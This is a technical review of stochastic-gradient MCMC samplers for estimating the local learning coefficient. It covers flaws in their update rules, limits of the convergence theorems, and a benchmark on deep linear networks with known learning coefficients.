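The injected noise matters most for the thermostat. In the original, it stays fixed while the friction α rises, and the difference between them offsets the batch noise. In the benchmark's version, the injected noise rises with the friction, so no difference develops. The mean squared momentum is then ε(1 + B/α), which exceeds ε at any friction, so α keeps growing without reaching an equilibrium. Higher friction reduces the excess temperature only by slowing the chain, as a smaller step size would. The version's one advantage is that directions without gradient noise stay at the correct temperature instead of falling below it.

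The missing square in the friction update is probably a misprint. Taken literally, it sets the thermostat's target for the mean squared momentum to Dε² instead of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁷, this target is 100 times too low for a network of 100,000 parameters and 10 times too high for one of 100 million.

The halved gradient is more serious, and the benchmark's SGHMC has it too. It looks like a leftover from SGLD, where the gradient's factor of ε/2 goes with noise of variance ε. In the momentum update of Chen and colleagues, the gradient and the noise variance carry the same factor, so halving the gradient alone is equivalent to doubling the temperature. The chain then samples from the square root of the intended density, and each steep direction contributes 1 instead of ½ to the LLC estimate. A chain with small steps that mixes fully would give twice the true LLC. The thermostat cannot correct this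 because it depends only on the momentum. Yet both samplers come close to the true values in the benchmark at their best step sizes. Either the code differs from the pseudocode, or the chains are too short to equilibrate in many directions and the resulting underestimate cancels the doubling.

Moving the weights with the old momentum makes the update less stable. On the quadratic, the update as printed diverges once εh reaches 2α, which is 0.2 at a friction of α = 0.1. Using the new momentum would raise this limit to 7.6.

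### A thermostat or a step size for each parameter

The direct remedy for unequal noise is to give each weight its own friction. Li, Chen and colleagues, from the group that developed RMSPropSGLD, use such a sampler in *High-Order Stochastic Gradient Thermostats for Bayesian Learning of Deep Models*. It stores a momentum and a thermostat for every parameter. *Thermostat-assisted continuously-tempered Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian learning* (2017) also uses independent thermostats. In the example with half the directions flat, each friction would settle at A + B_i, every temperature would be 1, and the estimate would be correct.

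This works only when the noise lines up with individual weights, a limit it shares with diagonal preconditioning. In the two-weight example, where the steep and flat directions run diagonally to the weights, noise that follows the curvature has the same average size for both weights. Both thermostats then settle at the same friction, so the steep direction is too hot and the flat direction too cold. Ding and colleagues derive a thermostat with a full D × D matrix of frictions that would handle this, but they consider it too computationally demanding and use a single friction instead.

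Springenberg, Klein and colleagues added preconditioning to SGHMC's momentum updates in *Bayesian Optimization with Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016), because they found that the best step size and friction depended heavily on the model and dataset. Their scale-adapted SGHMC keeps a running average V of each parameter's squared gradient, as RMSProp does, but uses the gradient of the whole log posterior. It multiplies the gradient step by 1/√V, scales the injected noise to match, and reduces that noise to account for minibatch noise, which it also estimates from V. The averaging window lengthens where the gradient is mostly noise, as it is near a minimum.

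Springenberg and colleagues do all of this adaptation during burn-in and freeze V before recording any draws, so the preconditioner is constant and the correction term Γ is zero. This avoids the error RMSPropSGLD makes by omitting Γ, and other samplers could easily do the same.

The quadratic calculation suggests how much the combination could gain. For the benchmark's settings with c = a, the table gives the range of curvatures for which one step size keeps each direction within 10%. The calculation ignores γ and assumes exact noise estimates.

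| Sampler | Ratio of steepest to flattest curvature |
|---|---|
| SGLD | 54 |
| SGHMC, batch noise not subtracted | about 54 |
| SGHMC, batch noise subtracted | 540 |
| RMSPropSGLD | 2,900 |
| Scale-adapted SGHMC | 290,000 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the noise can be subtracted only while the friction is large enough to cover it. With the defaults of Springenberg and colleagues (a step size of 0.01 in their parametrisation and a momentum loss of 5% per step), the benchmark's batch noise violates this condition at every curvature above about 0.1. Meeting the condition would require a smaller step size or more friction. The method would also need a stability constant for inactive ReLU units, and at a degenerate minimum a frozen V cannot account for noise that changes with position.

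The evidence so far concerns prediction. Springenberg and colleagues' method gave better test likelihood than SGHMC on three of four small regression datasets, even with SGHMC tuned separately for each. When SGHMC had to use one setting for all four, its average log-likelihood on the yacht dataset fell to −13.6, against −1.1 for the adapted version. *Towards Scalable Bayesian Optimization via Gradient-Informed Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the method for the same purpose, fitting a model to a few expensive measurements. Hitchcock and Hoogland name preconditioned and scale-adapted SGHMC as natural candidates for their benchmark, which would reveal errors in volume.

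## What convergence theorems prove for these samplers and where they stop

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate whether the chain converges and how far its stationary distribution is from the target. For a general loss, one needs a theorem showing that the chain converges to a stationary distribution and that this distribution is close to the localised tempered posterior. Such theorems exist, but their conditions exclude deep linear networks, for which λ is known exactly.

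### The standard conditions

In *Ergodicity For SDEs and Approximations*, Mattingly, Stuart and Higham prove that a chain converges exponentially fast to a single stationary distribution if it meets two conditions. The first uses a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far out the chain is. After one step from w, the average of V must be at most aV(w) + b, with a < 1, so a chain that is far out moves inward on average. The second condition is that, from anywhere in a bounded central region, the chain has at least a fixed probability of landing in a common set.

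The second ingredient usually survives when finite steps replace the continuous process, because it concerns only a bounded region. The first concerns the whole space, and finite steps can destroy it. Mattingly and colleagues prove that small enough steps preserve it if V is roughly quadratic and the gradient is globally Lipschitz, which means that for some constant α and all pairs of points

‖∇log π(w₁) − ∇log π(w₂)‖ ≤ α·‖w₁ − w₂‖

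The gradient can then grow at most linearly with distance. Much SGLD theory assumes this inequality directly. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the main alternative, which Teh, Thiery and Vollmer used in 2016, limits the gradient's growth in a similar way. It requires a function V with bounded second derivatives such that ‖∇V‖² + ‖∇log π‖² is at most a constant times V. V then grows at most quadratically, so the gradient again grows at most linearly. A 2015 framework by Chen, Ding and Carin covers SGMCMC more broadly, but for SGLD its conditions imply the same inequality.

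These conditions restrict how the loss grows far from the minimum but allow it to be flat at the minimum. For example, the loss w⁴/(1 + w²) satisfies the Lipschitz condition and has λ = 1/4. The sharper accuracy results assume strong convexity, which rules out flat directions because it requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

### How far constant-step SGLD can end up from the target

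Brosse and colleagues assume that each example's loss is convex, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives, and that the total curvature grows in proportion to n in every direction. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. With full gradients and a step size proportional to 1/n, the sampler's distance to the posterior shrinks like 1/√n, as fast as the posterior narrows.

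With batches of fixed size, the distance need not shrink, as a one-parameter regression showed. More generally, SGLD's stationary distribution approaches that of stochastic gradient descent, which injects no noise. SGLD's variance stays of order nε while the posterior's falls like 1/n, so on a large dataset batch noise determines almost all of the spread of the draws. In a two-parameter logistic regression with up to 100,000 examples, the distance between the average of the draws and the posterior's peak fell like 1/n with full gradients but levelled off with SGLD.

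LLC estimation magnifies this error because it multiplies the excess loss by nβ. Suppose that, with batches of 500, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 10% too much at a million examples. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ), the quadratic formula gives an excess of 85% at ten million. Brosse and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the step faster than 1/n, enlarge the batch, or both. If the step is proportional to n^(−p) and the batch to n^q, setting p + q = 2 keeps the accuracy fixed, and total computation grows roughly in proportion to n.

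Their assumptions rule out a wholly flat direction, where the only curvature is γ, which does not grow with n. The result therefore explains the bias in steep directions but not in flat ones.

### Guarantees with a preconditioner

Besides strong convexity and a Lipschitz gradient, the theorem of Bhattacharya and Jiang for a position-dependent preconditioner requires upper and lower bounds on G and allows G to vary only a little. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of −log π, and κ_G the ratio of the largest to the smallest value that G can take. Between any two points, the inverse of G may change by less than

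1/(κ²κ_G² − 1)

of its smallest value. With curvatures that differ by a factor of 10 and preconditioning factors that differ by √10, as RMSProp would give, the limit is 0.1%. For the earlier table's curvatures, from 100 down to 0.001, it is about 10⁻¹⁵. A preconditioner that meets this condition is practically constant.

RMSPropSGLD also fails the other conditions. Its G depends on past gradients as well as the current position, and G has no positive lower bound if gradients can grow without limit. The bound that Li and colleagues cite for omitting Γ assumes bounded derivatives and shrinking steps, so it does not establish convergence here.

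Mattingly and colleagues prove that the continuous process underlying momentum samplers converges exponentially fast for losses that grow like any even power of the distance, even though the noise acts only on the momentum. This result covers the process that SGHMC approximates, but not SGHMC's finite steps.

### Losses that grow faster than quadratically

Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the squared-error loss of an N-layer linear network is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Each entry of the product of N weight matrices has degree N, and squaring the error doubles the degree. When the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero. The gradient therefore grows like the (2N − 1)th power of the distance from the origin, which is linear only for N = 1. Their benchmark includes networks with up to 40 layers,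 so the loss can have degree 80.

Both standard conditions thus fail for every linear network with at least two layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute the rapid growth to degenerate critical points, which these networks do have, but w² + w⁴ also violates the conditions and its minimum is non-degenerate.

Without a growth condition, even the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with exact gradients, can diverge. Roberts and Tweedie showed this in 1996 for a class of polynomial targets. Mattingly and colleagues analyze the drift −x³, which corresponds to a fourth-power loss. The continuous process converges exponentially fast, but the discrete chain, from any starting point and with any time step Δt, has a positive probability of satisfying |x| ≥ 2ᵗ/√Δt after every step t. This can happen when a very large first noise draw sends the chain so far out that each gradient step overshoots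 zero and lands farther away on the other side.

This probability can be negligible, since the proof uses a first draw of at least 12/Δt standard deviations, which is 1,200 at Δt = 0.01. The result rules out a convergence theorem over infinite time, but it does not show that a chain of 50,000 steps will diverge.

*Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) fixes the total time and lets the steps shrink. For drifts that grow like a power greater than one, the average of |x|^p over runs goes to infinity for every p ≥ 1. This happens because |x| grows double-exponentially in some runs, and the probability of those runs falls no faster than exponentially as the number of steps grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland overstate the result when they summarise it as divergence whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The theorem does not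 cover growth like x·log|x|, and it concerns averages over runs. Almost every individual path still converges to the exact one as the steps shrink, by an earlier theorem of Gyöngy that Hutzenthaler and colleagues cite.

Their simulations show that estimates can agree closely and still share a large error, which discarding the runs that overflow does not remove. They simulated a process with cubic drift and noise that grows with x, and estimated its mean square ten times at each noise level, with 100,000 runs per estimate. At a moderate noise level, the ten estimates lay between 0.73 and 0.77, while the true value was 0.96. At a higher one, five of the ten overflowed and the other five lay between 0.51 and 0.55, while the true value was 1.54.

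### The fourth-power loss at LLC settings

For L = w⁴, the gradient is 4w³, so without noise and with negligible γ the SGLD step is

w_new = w·(1 − 2εnβw²)

When w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), a step leaves the chain farther from the minimum than before. At the benchmark's nβ, the target has a standard deviation of 0.035, and its density falls to 1/e of its peak at |w| = 0.06.

| Step size ε | Threshold for \|w\| | Standard deviation of one step's noise | Share of the target beyond the threshold |
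|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.010 | about 10⁻⁶⁰³ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.12 | 0.032 | 0.000004% |
| 10⁻² | 0.037 | 0.10 | 35% |

At ε = 10⁻², the first noise draw has a 71% chance of taking the chain past the threshold. From w = 0.1, the next two gradient steps take the chain to −1.3 and then to about 3,500. At 10⁻⁴, a single draw would have to be 37 standard deviations from zero to cross the threshold, so no realistic chain diverges.

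The middle row is less safe than its last column suggests. One step's noise is almost as wide as the whole target, so the chain spreads more widely than the target. By a rough calculation, the chain escapes after a few thousand steps, so a run of 50,000 steps would almost certainly diverge.

In a network, other directions usually become unstable at smaller step sizes than the fourth-power direction does. A quadratic direction of curvature 1, for example, becomes unstable at ε = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. So when a short chain starts at the minimum and its steps are small enough for the steep directions there, rapid growth of the loss far from the minimum is mainly an obstacle to proofs.

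### Taming and the RMSProp cap

Numerical analysts prevent this kind of divergence by "taming" the drift. If h is the gradient of −log π, a tamed sampler replaces the gradient step (ε/2)·h with

(ε/2)·h / (1 + (ε/2)·‖h‖)

Near the minimum, the denominator is close to 1, so taming hardly changes the step. Far from it, the step is never longer than 1. *The Tamed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2017) gives explicit error bounds for this scheme when the gradient grows faster than linearly, and includes a version that tames each coordinate separately. According to *kTULA* (2025), the crucial property is that the tamed drift grows at most linearly.

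Later work has weakened the other assumptions. *Tamed Langevin sampling under weaker conditions* (2024) replaces convexity with a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any function by a constant times its average squared gradient and so limits bottlenecks between regions. The localised tempered posterior of a linear network appears to satisfy one, because far from the trained weights the Gaussian pull dominates any outward slope of the loss, but the constant could still be extremely large. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) reviews extensions to minibatch gradients. However, the results it describes use exact gradients when the target is non-convex, its gradients grow rapidly, and only a functional inequality of this kind is assumed.

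RMSProp has a similar cap built in. Since the newest squared gradient enters the running average with weight 1 − b, v is at least (1 − b)·g², and therefore

|g|/√v ≤ 1/√(1 − b)

The gradient part of an RMSPropSGLD step is at most (ε/2)·nβ/√(1 − b), however steep the loss. The factor 1/√(1 − b) is 10 at b = 0.99 and about 32 at b = 0.999. The corresponding factor for AdamSGLD is about 7.3 at Adam's usual decay rates. For the fourth-power loss with exact gradients, an RMSPropSGLD gradient step leaves the chain no further from the minimum than the larger of the step bound above and its previous distance, which rules out the runaway growth that SGLD shows.

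RMSProp's rescaling resembles taming, but it does not vanish as the step size goes to zero, and neither does the bias from omitting Γ. Taming's change to the drift does vanish, so tamed schemes recover the target. The theorems for tamed samplers also do not apply directly to RMSProp, because its drift depends on the chain's history.

RMSProp caps the gradient step but not the noise. In a coordinate whose gradients have been small, the noise in one step has a standard deviation of √(ε/(√v + s)), which can reach √(ε/s). With ε = 10⁻⁷ and s = 0.00001 this is 0.1, more than the whole width of the fourth-power target. Tamed samplers leave the noise at √ε in every coordinate. In a network, the weights multiply one another, so a large random move in one coordinate can sharply raise the loss and the gradients in others. The cap on the gradient step then slows the return. RMSProp also doesn't cap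 the localising pull, because the pull does not enter v. The uncapped noise and pull may explain why RMSPropSGLD still fails at large step sizes in the benchmark.

### The missing local theory

No published theorem covers the setting in which researchers estimate the LLC, where a chain starts at a degenerate minimum, takes constant steps with minibatch gradients, and is kept nearby only by a Gaussian localising term. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that convergence results like the global ones may be provable on a compact parameter space, but their own chains are not confined to one, so such a theorem would not explain their results. The closest work they identify, by Zhang, Liang and Charikar in 2017, analyses how SGLD reaches and escapes local minima, but for optimisation rather than sampling.

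Even if a theorem proved that the chain samples the localised tempered posterior, Lau and colleagues' claim that this distribution gives λ would remain a conjecture. The proof might also not apply to the chains as they are run, since they are far too short to equilibrate in flat directions.

A more useful theorem would cover such short runs, bounding the probability that the chain leaves a neighbourhood of w₀ within a given number of steps and showing that the average loss inside that neighbourhood exceeds the baseline by about λ/(nβ). Gyöngy's result on individual paths is a partial start, since it needs a Lipschitz condition only on bounded regions, which every polynomial loss satisfies. But it covers only exact gradients and vanishing steps, and it does not identify the region that a chain of fixed length explores. Hitchcock and Hoogland call this region the chain's "effective support"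 and regard understanding it as central to explaining why these samplers work.

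## Comparing samplers on linear networks with a known learning coefficient

Since no theorem covers short local chains, the best remaining test is to run a sampler on a model whose λ is already known. Hitchcock and Hoogland do this with deep linear networks, in a benchmark with a July 2025 version and an August 2026 revision. They measure the error in λ itself, while most earlier comparisons of these samplers scored predictions.

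### Where the true value comes from

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by their product. A single layer could represent the same functions, and its minimum would be non-degenerate. With two or more layers, many different sets of weights give the same product, so the minima are degenerate.

Calculating λ exactly requires a resolution of singularities, the step that Watanabe's proof takes from algebraic geometry. Miki Aoyagi carried it out for deep linear networks and published the result in 2024. The general formula depends on the width of every layer and on the rank r of the target matrix, which is the matrix that the network has to learn. Hitchcock and Hoogland's revision gives all layers the same width d, and the formula then reduces to

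λ = ½(2rd − r²) + (N+1)Δ²/(4N) + a(N−a)/(4N)

where Δ = d − r. The number a is the remainder when Δ is divided by N, except that a = N when the division is exact. The last term is never larger than N/16.

The first term is r(2d − r)/2 because a matrix of rank r can be changed in r(2d − r) independent ways without changing its rank, and each contributes ½, as a non-degenerate direction does. The other two terms are the λ of a smaller network of width Δ whose target is zero, and they account for all the degeneracy.

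For three layers of width 100 and a target of rank 20, Δ is 80. Dividing 80 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so a = 2. The three terms are 1,800, 2,133.3 and 0.17, which sum to λ = 3,933.5. The network has 30,000 weights, so a non-degenerate minimum would have λ = 15,000. In the next table, the width and rank stay fixed and the depth varies.

| Layers N | Weights D | D/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
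| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,933.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,560 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 3,440 |

Adding layers increases the number of weights but lowers λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) gives this trend as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks learn efficiently. In this example, λ stops falling at 80 layers, where it reaches 3,420.

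### Which weights the formula applies to

Aoyagi's formula gives the λ of the most degenerate optimal weights. Other optimal weights of the same network can have a larger λ, so for them the formula gives a lower bound.

The local learning coefficient λ can differ between optima, even in a linear network with two 2 × 2 weight matrices and a target of zero. The formula gives λ = 1.5 for this network, which is the value when both matrices are zero. If the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero, the weights are still optimal, but any change to the second matrix raises the loss quadratically. Its four entries contribute ½ each, so λ = 2. Scaling down any pair of matrices whose product is zero brings the pair arbitrarily close to the point where both are zero without changing λ, so λ at that point is no higher than at any other optimum.

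The July 2025 version of the benchmark generated its weights the way Lau and colleagues had. It drew random matrices, lowered the rank of each with probability ½ by setting rows or columns to zero, and used their product as the target. This often produces weights that are not the most degenerate. In the three-layer example, suppose the procedure lowers the rank of one matrix to 20 and leaves the other two invertible. Changing the low-rank matrix alone can then produce any change in the product, so 10,000 directions raise the loss quadratically and λ = 5,000. The formula still gives 3,933.5, so a perfect sampler would appear to overestimate λ by 27%. With three layers, the procedure lowers the rank of exactly one matrix with probability ⅜.

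The revision fixes this by starting its chains at special parameters, for which the formula is exact. It also runs the samplers at generic parameters, which are less degenerate on average. In the earlier results, a sampler that matched the formula was underestimating λ wherever the formula gave too low a value. This also applies to the close agreement that Lau and colleagues found between SGLD and the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

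The sign convention for the relative error also changed. The July 2025 version defines the error as (estimate − λ)/λ, so a positive value means the estimate is too high. The revision reverses the subtraction, so a positive value means the estimate is too low.

### The design

The benchmark compares SGLD, RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT over a range of step sizes. It groups networks into four size classes, named for their approximate parameter count. In each class, Hitchcock and Hoogland generate 100 learning problems, each with its own architecture and target. The table gives the ranges from the July 2025 version, where each layer's width was drawn separately. The last column is calculated from those ranges.

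| Class | Layers | Layer width | Average number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 450,000 |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | 3.3 million |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 17 million |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 64 million |

The classes overlap heavily, since a network in the 100M class can have as few as 500,000 parameters.

All problems use the same settings as the earlier calculations: a million examples, β = 1/log n, γ = 1, batches of 500, and 50,000 steps, of which 45,000 are burn-in. In July 2025, a set of 100 estimates took 7 GPU-hours for the 100M class and 0.9 GPU-hours for the 100K class. All the linear-network experiments together took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

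Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a single chain on each problem so that they could use their computation on more architectures. This is a reasonable choice for estimating λ. In equilibrium, nβ times the excess loss varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about √λ, which for λ = 3,933.5 is 63, or 1.6% of λ, so one equilibrium draw is nearly enough in a network of this size. But with a single chain they could not check whether different chains settle at different levels, which is a standard check on a sampler.

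### The noisy baseline

The printed estimator takes its baseline, the loss at w₀, from the first batch of 500 examples, so the baseline includes the label noise of those examples. If the label noise has variance σ² in each of the d coordinates, the batch loss at w₀ has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d/m), with m = 500, and the estimator multiplies this by nβ ≈ 72,400.

The July 2025 version sets σ² to ¼. The table shows the resulting error for three-layer networks whose target has rank d/5.

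| Width d | λ | Standard deviation from the baseline | Share of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,933.5 | 11,400 | 291% |
| 500 | 98,333.5 | 25,600 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 393,333.5 | 36,200 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 3,540,000 | 62,700 | 2% |

The error has mean zero, so it adds spread without shifting the average over many problems. The added spread is the same for every sampler at every step size. It hardly matters in wide networks, but in narrow ones it could completely hide the differences between samplers, and even the average over 100 problems of width 100 would be uncertain by 29%.

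Computing the baseline on the full dataset would remove nearly all of this error. It takes 2,000 forward passes, while the chain takes 50,000 forward and backward passes. The code may already improve on the printed formula, as seems likely for the momentum samplers. If it does not, the spread in the 100K class reflects error in the baseline more than differences between the samplers.

### The usable range of step sizes

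Hitchcock and Hoogland found in both versions that RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other three samplers, most clearly in the middle size classes. In July 2025 they reported that every sampler had a mean error of about zero at some step size, but the quadratic calculation showed that a match at one step size is weak evidence.

They also recorded the share of runs that ended in NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation. This usually happens because the chain has diverged. In the July 2025 results, a significant fraction of SGLD's runs diverged at the same step sizes where its mean error was close to zero. That mean covers only the networks on which SGLD did not diverge, which are probably the ones whose steepest directions are least steep.

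The three-layer network above shows why a single step size works poorly here. Its simplest special parameters give every layer a 20 × 20 identity block and an 80 × 80 block of zeros. With inputs uniform between −10 and 10 and σ² = ¼, as in July 2025, we can estimate the step size each part of the network requires.

- The first part has 3,600 quadratic directions, which should contribute 1,800. Of these, 3,200 have a curvature of about 67 and 400 have a curvature of about 200. Batch noise keeps their contribution within about 12% of the right value only if ε is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.
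- The zero blocks should contribute the other 2,133. Their loss grows as the sixth power of the distance from w₀, so at first it is completely flat. The weights have to move about 0.017 each before the loss there reaches its proper level. At ε = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, noise alone takes roughly 250,000 steps to move them that far.

With that step size, a chain of 50,000 steps would miss almost all of the zero blocks' contribution and return about half the true λ. The chain needs ε = 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ to reach the right level within the burn-in, but at that step size the quadratic directions contribute about 3,000 instead of 1,800, so the total is roughly 30% too high. The two errors cancel at some step size between these values.

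RMSPropSGLD mostly avoids this conflict. The gradients in the zero blocks are tiny, because each weight there is multiplied by other weights close to zero, so RMSPropSGLD takes larger steps in those blocks. When the weights have moved 0.017, the step variance in the zero blocks is still about 45 times that in the identity blocks, and the ratio is larger before that. RMSPropSGLD covers the distance in at most about 5,500 steps, compared with 250,000 for SGLD, and its estimate is about 6% too high. These results require a stability constant well below 0.006.

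In this network the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, which is the best case for a diagonal preconditioner. The calculation does not cover cases where they don't line up.

### Mean error against spread

A sampler can have a small mean error because its errors on different networks cancel. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also plot the mean of the relative error over the 100 problems against its standard deviation, with one point for each step size. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD achieved better combinations of mean and standard deviation than the other samplers.

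The plots leave out any setting where 10% or more of the runs ended in NaN. The rule is sensible, but a sampler can still fail on up to nine problems out of 100 without penalty, which favours samplers that fail on the hardest networks.

The standard deviation combines the randomness of the chain, the noise in the baseline, and real differences in bias between architectures. The differences in bias matter most to a user, since a bias that was the same for every network would not distort comparisons. The baseline noise is common to all five samplers, so it cannot explain the advantage of the adaptive ones and can only make that advantage look smaller.

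### Order preservation

People who use the LLC often care more about whether it rose or fell during training than about its value. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compute an order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of problems whose estimates are in the same order as their true values. With 100 problems there are 4,950 pairs, and guessing would order about half of them correctly.

RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD preserved the order of the networks' learning coefficients over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, at least in the larger models. They also began to order the networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates. This makes sense if a chain with small steps underestimates every coefficient by a similar factor, because a common factor does not change their order.

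Order preservation is a fairly easy test here, though. Widths in the 100M class ran from 500 to 3,000 in July 2025, and λ grows roughly with the square of the width. Two networks of widths 1,000 and 2,000 differ in λ by a factor of about four, so a sampler could be wrong by 50% on both and still rank them correctly. Someone who follows one network through training compares values that may differ by only a few per cent. A high order preservation rate in the benchmark does not show that a sampler will rank such close values correctly, and I would want a test in which all the networks have the same architecture before concluding that it will.

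### How each sampler fails

When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD fails abruptly, with large spikes in its loss trace and estimates orders of magnitude above D/2. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss traces that the step size is too high. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage of RMSPropSGLD because a user can notice it without knowing λ.

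The preference is reasonable, since a wrong estimate that looks right is more harmful than a crash. But an abrupt failure only reveals step sizes above the point where the sampler fails. Just below that point, RMSPropSGLD can have a stable trace but a substantial bias from batch noise. The limit of D/2 also does not rule out large errors, since it allows an estimate almost four times too high in the three-layer example and 58 times too high in the 40-layer network of the same width.

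### The effect of network size

The adaptive samplers do better at every size, but by different margins, and at 100K parameters they appear better less clearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem and call for more investigation. The noisy baseline is another possible explanation, because its error relative to λ is largest in narrow networks, and the 100K class has the narrowest.

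In the revision, the margin at 100M is also narrower than at 10M. Depth may be part of the reason. In the identity blocks of the simplest special parameters, the same small change to any layer has the same effect on the output, so the curvature along the direction that changes all layers together is N times the curvature along each weight. A diagonal preconditioner cannot correct this, for the same reason it could not help in the two-weight example, where the steep and flat directions were diagonal.

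For a target of rank d/5 and a step size that makes the contribution of the ordinary quadratic directions 10% too high, the shared directions raise the estimate, by a rough calculation, by a further 12% of λ with 20 layers and about 25% with 40. In July 2025, only the 100M class had networks with more than 20 layers. Varying depth at a fixed width would show whether this is the cause.

### What linear networks cannot test

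Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, worked out the shape of the set of optimal weights in a deep linear network and proved that λ equals half the set's codimension (D minus its dimension). In the three-layer example, the optimal weights form a set of dimension 22,133 in a space of dimension 30,000, so the codimension is 7,867. For analytic functions in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because λ equals this bound.

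The one-weight model that predicts w² falls outside this mild class. Its only optimal weight is zero, so the codimension is 1 and half the codimension is ½, but λ is ¼. The benchmark contains no minimum of this kind, and the revision acknowledges that λ is always half the local codimension in its networks. A method could therefore get a perfect score by counting the directions that lead away from the set of optimal weights and adding ½ for each, without measuring how slowly the loss rises along any of them.

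This matters especially for RMSPropSGLD. Without the correction term Γ, it returns ½ for the w² model, which is half the codimension and twice the true λ. Omitting Γ also has unusually little effect on linear networks. Their output is linear in each single weight, so its derivative with respect to a weight does not depend on that weight. Near the minimum, nearly all of the gradient noise comes from label noise, which contributes 25 in the three-layer example, compared with an average excess loss of about 0.05. Each weight's preconditioning factor therefore depends on the other weights but hardly at all on its own value, so Γ is close to zero.

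So the good scores of RMSPropSGLD show that its step sizes suit these networks, but they provide almost no evidence about the bias from omitting Γ in models where one weight acts more than once, as in the w² model.

Some extensions would need no new theory. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also found that reordering the layer widths does not change the codimension if the target is zero. Networks with widths 10, 100, 10, 100 and 10, 100, 100, 10 have 3,000 and 12,000 weights, but λ is 50 for both at their most degenerate weights. If a sampler gave different estimates for the two, that would reveal a bias that depends on the number of parameters. This comparison is not possible in the revision, because its networks have layers of equal width.

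A benchmark could also use ReLU networks. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* concludes, by dividing the input space into regions, that their learning coefficients are equivalent to those of linear networks. That result would let a benchmark add a nonlinearity and inactive units while keeping a known λ.

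## Bias at more and less degenerate minima

The main benchmark in the August 2026 revision starts every chain at special parameters, the most degenerate optimal weights. In an appendix, Hitchcock and Hoogland repeat the comparison at generic parameters, which are less degenerate on average, and find that every sampler behaves differently at the two kinds of parameter. The networks have 2 to 5 layers of width 5 to 50, and at most 12,500 weights. The chains use the same settings as before.

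### Constructing generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland start from partial permutation matrices, which contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Such a matrix copies some of its inputs to its outputs and drops the rest. For generic parameters, they draw the number of copied inputs separately for each layer, between 1 and the width d, and shuffle the rows and columns. If the product of the layers is zero, they draw again. For special parameters, every layer copies the same r inputs, with r at most d/2.

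They then apply random changes of basis to both kinds, which does not change λ. They insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring layers, and transform the input and output sides in the same way. Each random matrix consists of a rotation, a stretch by factors between 0.61 and 1.65, and another rotation.

In the three-layer example of the previous section, steep and flat directions lined up with individual weights, so RMSPropSGLD could take longer steps in the flat blocks. After a random rotation, every weight in a layer contributes to both steep and flat directions, so the weights have similar average gradients and RMSPropSGLD's diagonal preconditioner gives them similar step sizes. The adaptive samplers' advantage in large models must then come mostly from something else, perhaps the separate scale they set for each layer and network, or the cap on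 each gradient step, which keeps chains from diverging.

### Calculating λ at any optimal weights

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that a change of basis can turn one set of weights into another exactly when every product of consecutive layers has the same rank in both. These ranks also determine where a set of weights lies among the optimal ones.

The optimal weights form several sheets that cross one another. Of the d independent signals that enter an equal-width network, r reach the output and Δ = d − r get lost. On a typical point of a sheet, each lost signal disappears at exactly one layer. The numbers e₁, …, e_N of signals lost at each layer add up to Δ and identify the sheet. From the formulas of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, its codimension is

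r(2d − r) + ½(Δ² + e₁² + … + e_N²)

and λ is half the smallest codimension among the sheets that pass through the weights. A sheet passes through them if, for every run of consecutive layers, it loses no more signals in that run than d minus the rank of the run's product. Special parameters lie on every sheet, including the one that spreads the losses most evenly, and this gives them the lowest λ.

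The table shows three sets of optimal weights for a two-layer network of width 40 whose target has rank 10.

| Ranks of the two layers | Directions in which the loss is quadratic | Their contribution to λ | Contribution of flatter directions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (special) | 700 | 350 | 337.5 | 687.5 |
| 20 and 20 (a typical generic draw) | 1,200 | 600 | 87.5 | 687.5 |
| 40 and 10 (an uneven generic draw) | 1,600 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

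The first two rows have the same λ, but at the special parameters almost half of λ comes from directions with zero second derivative, which a sampler has to handle quite differently from the other directions.

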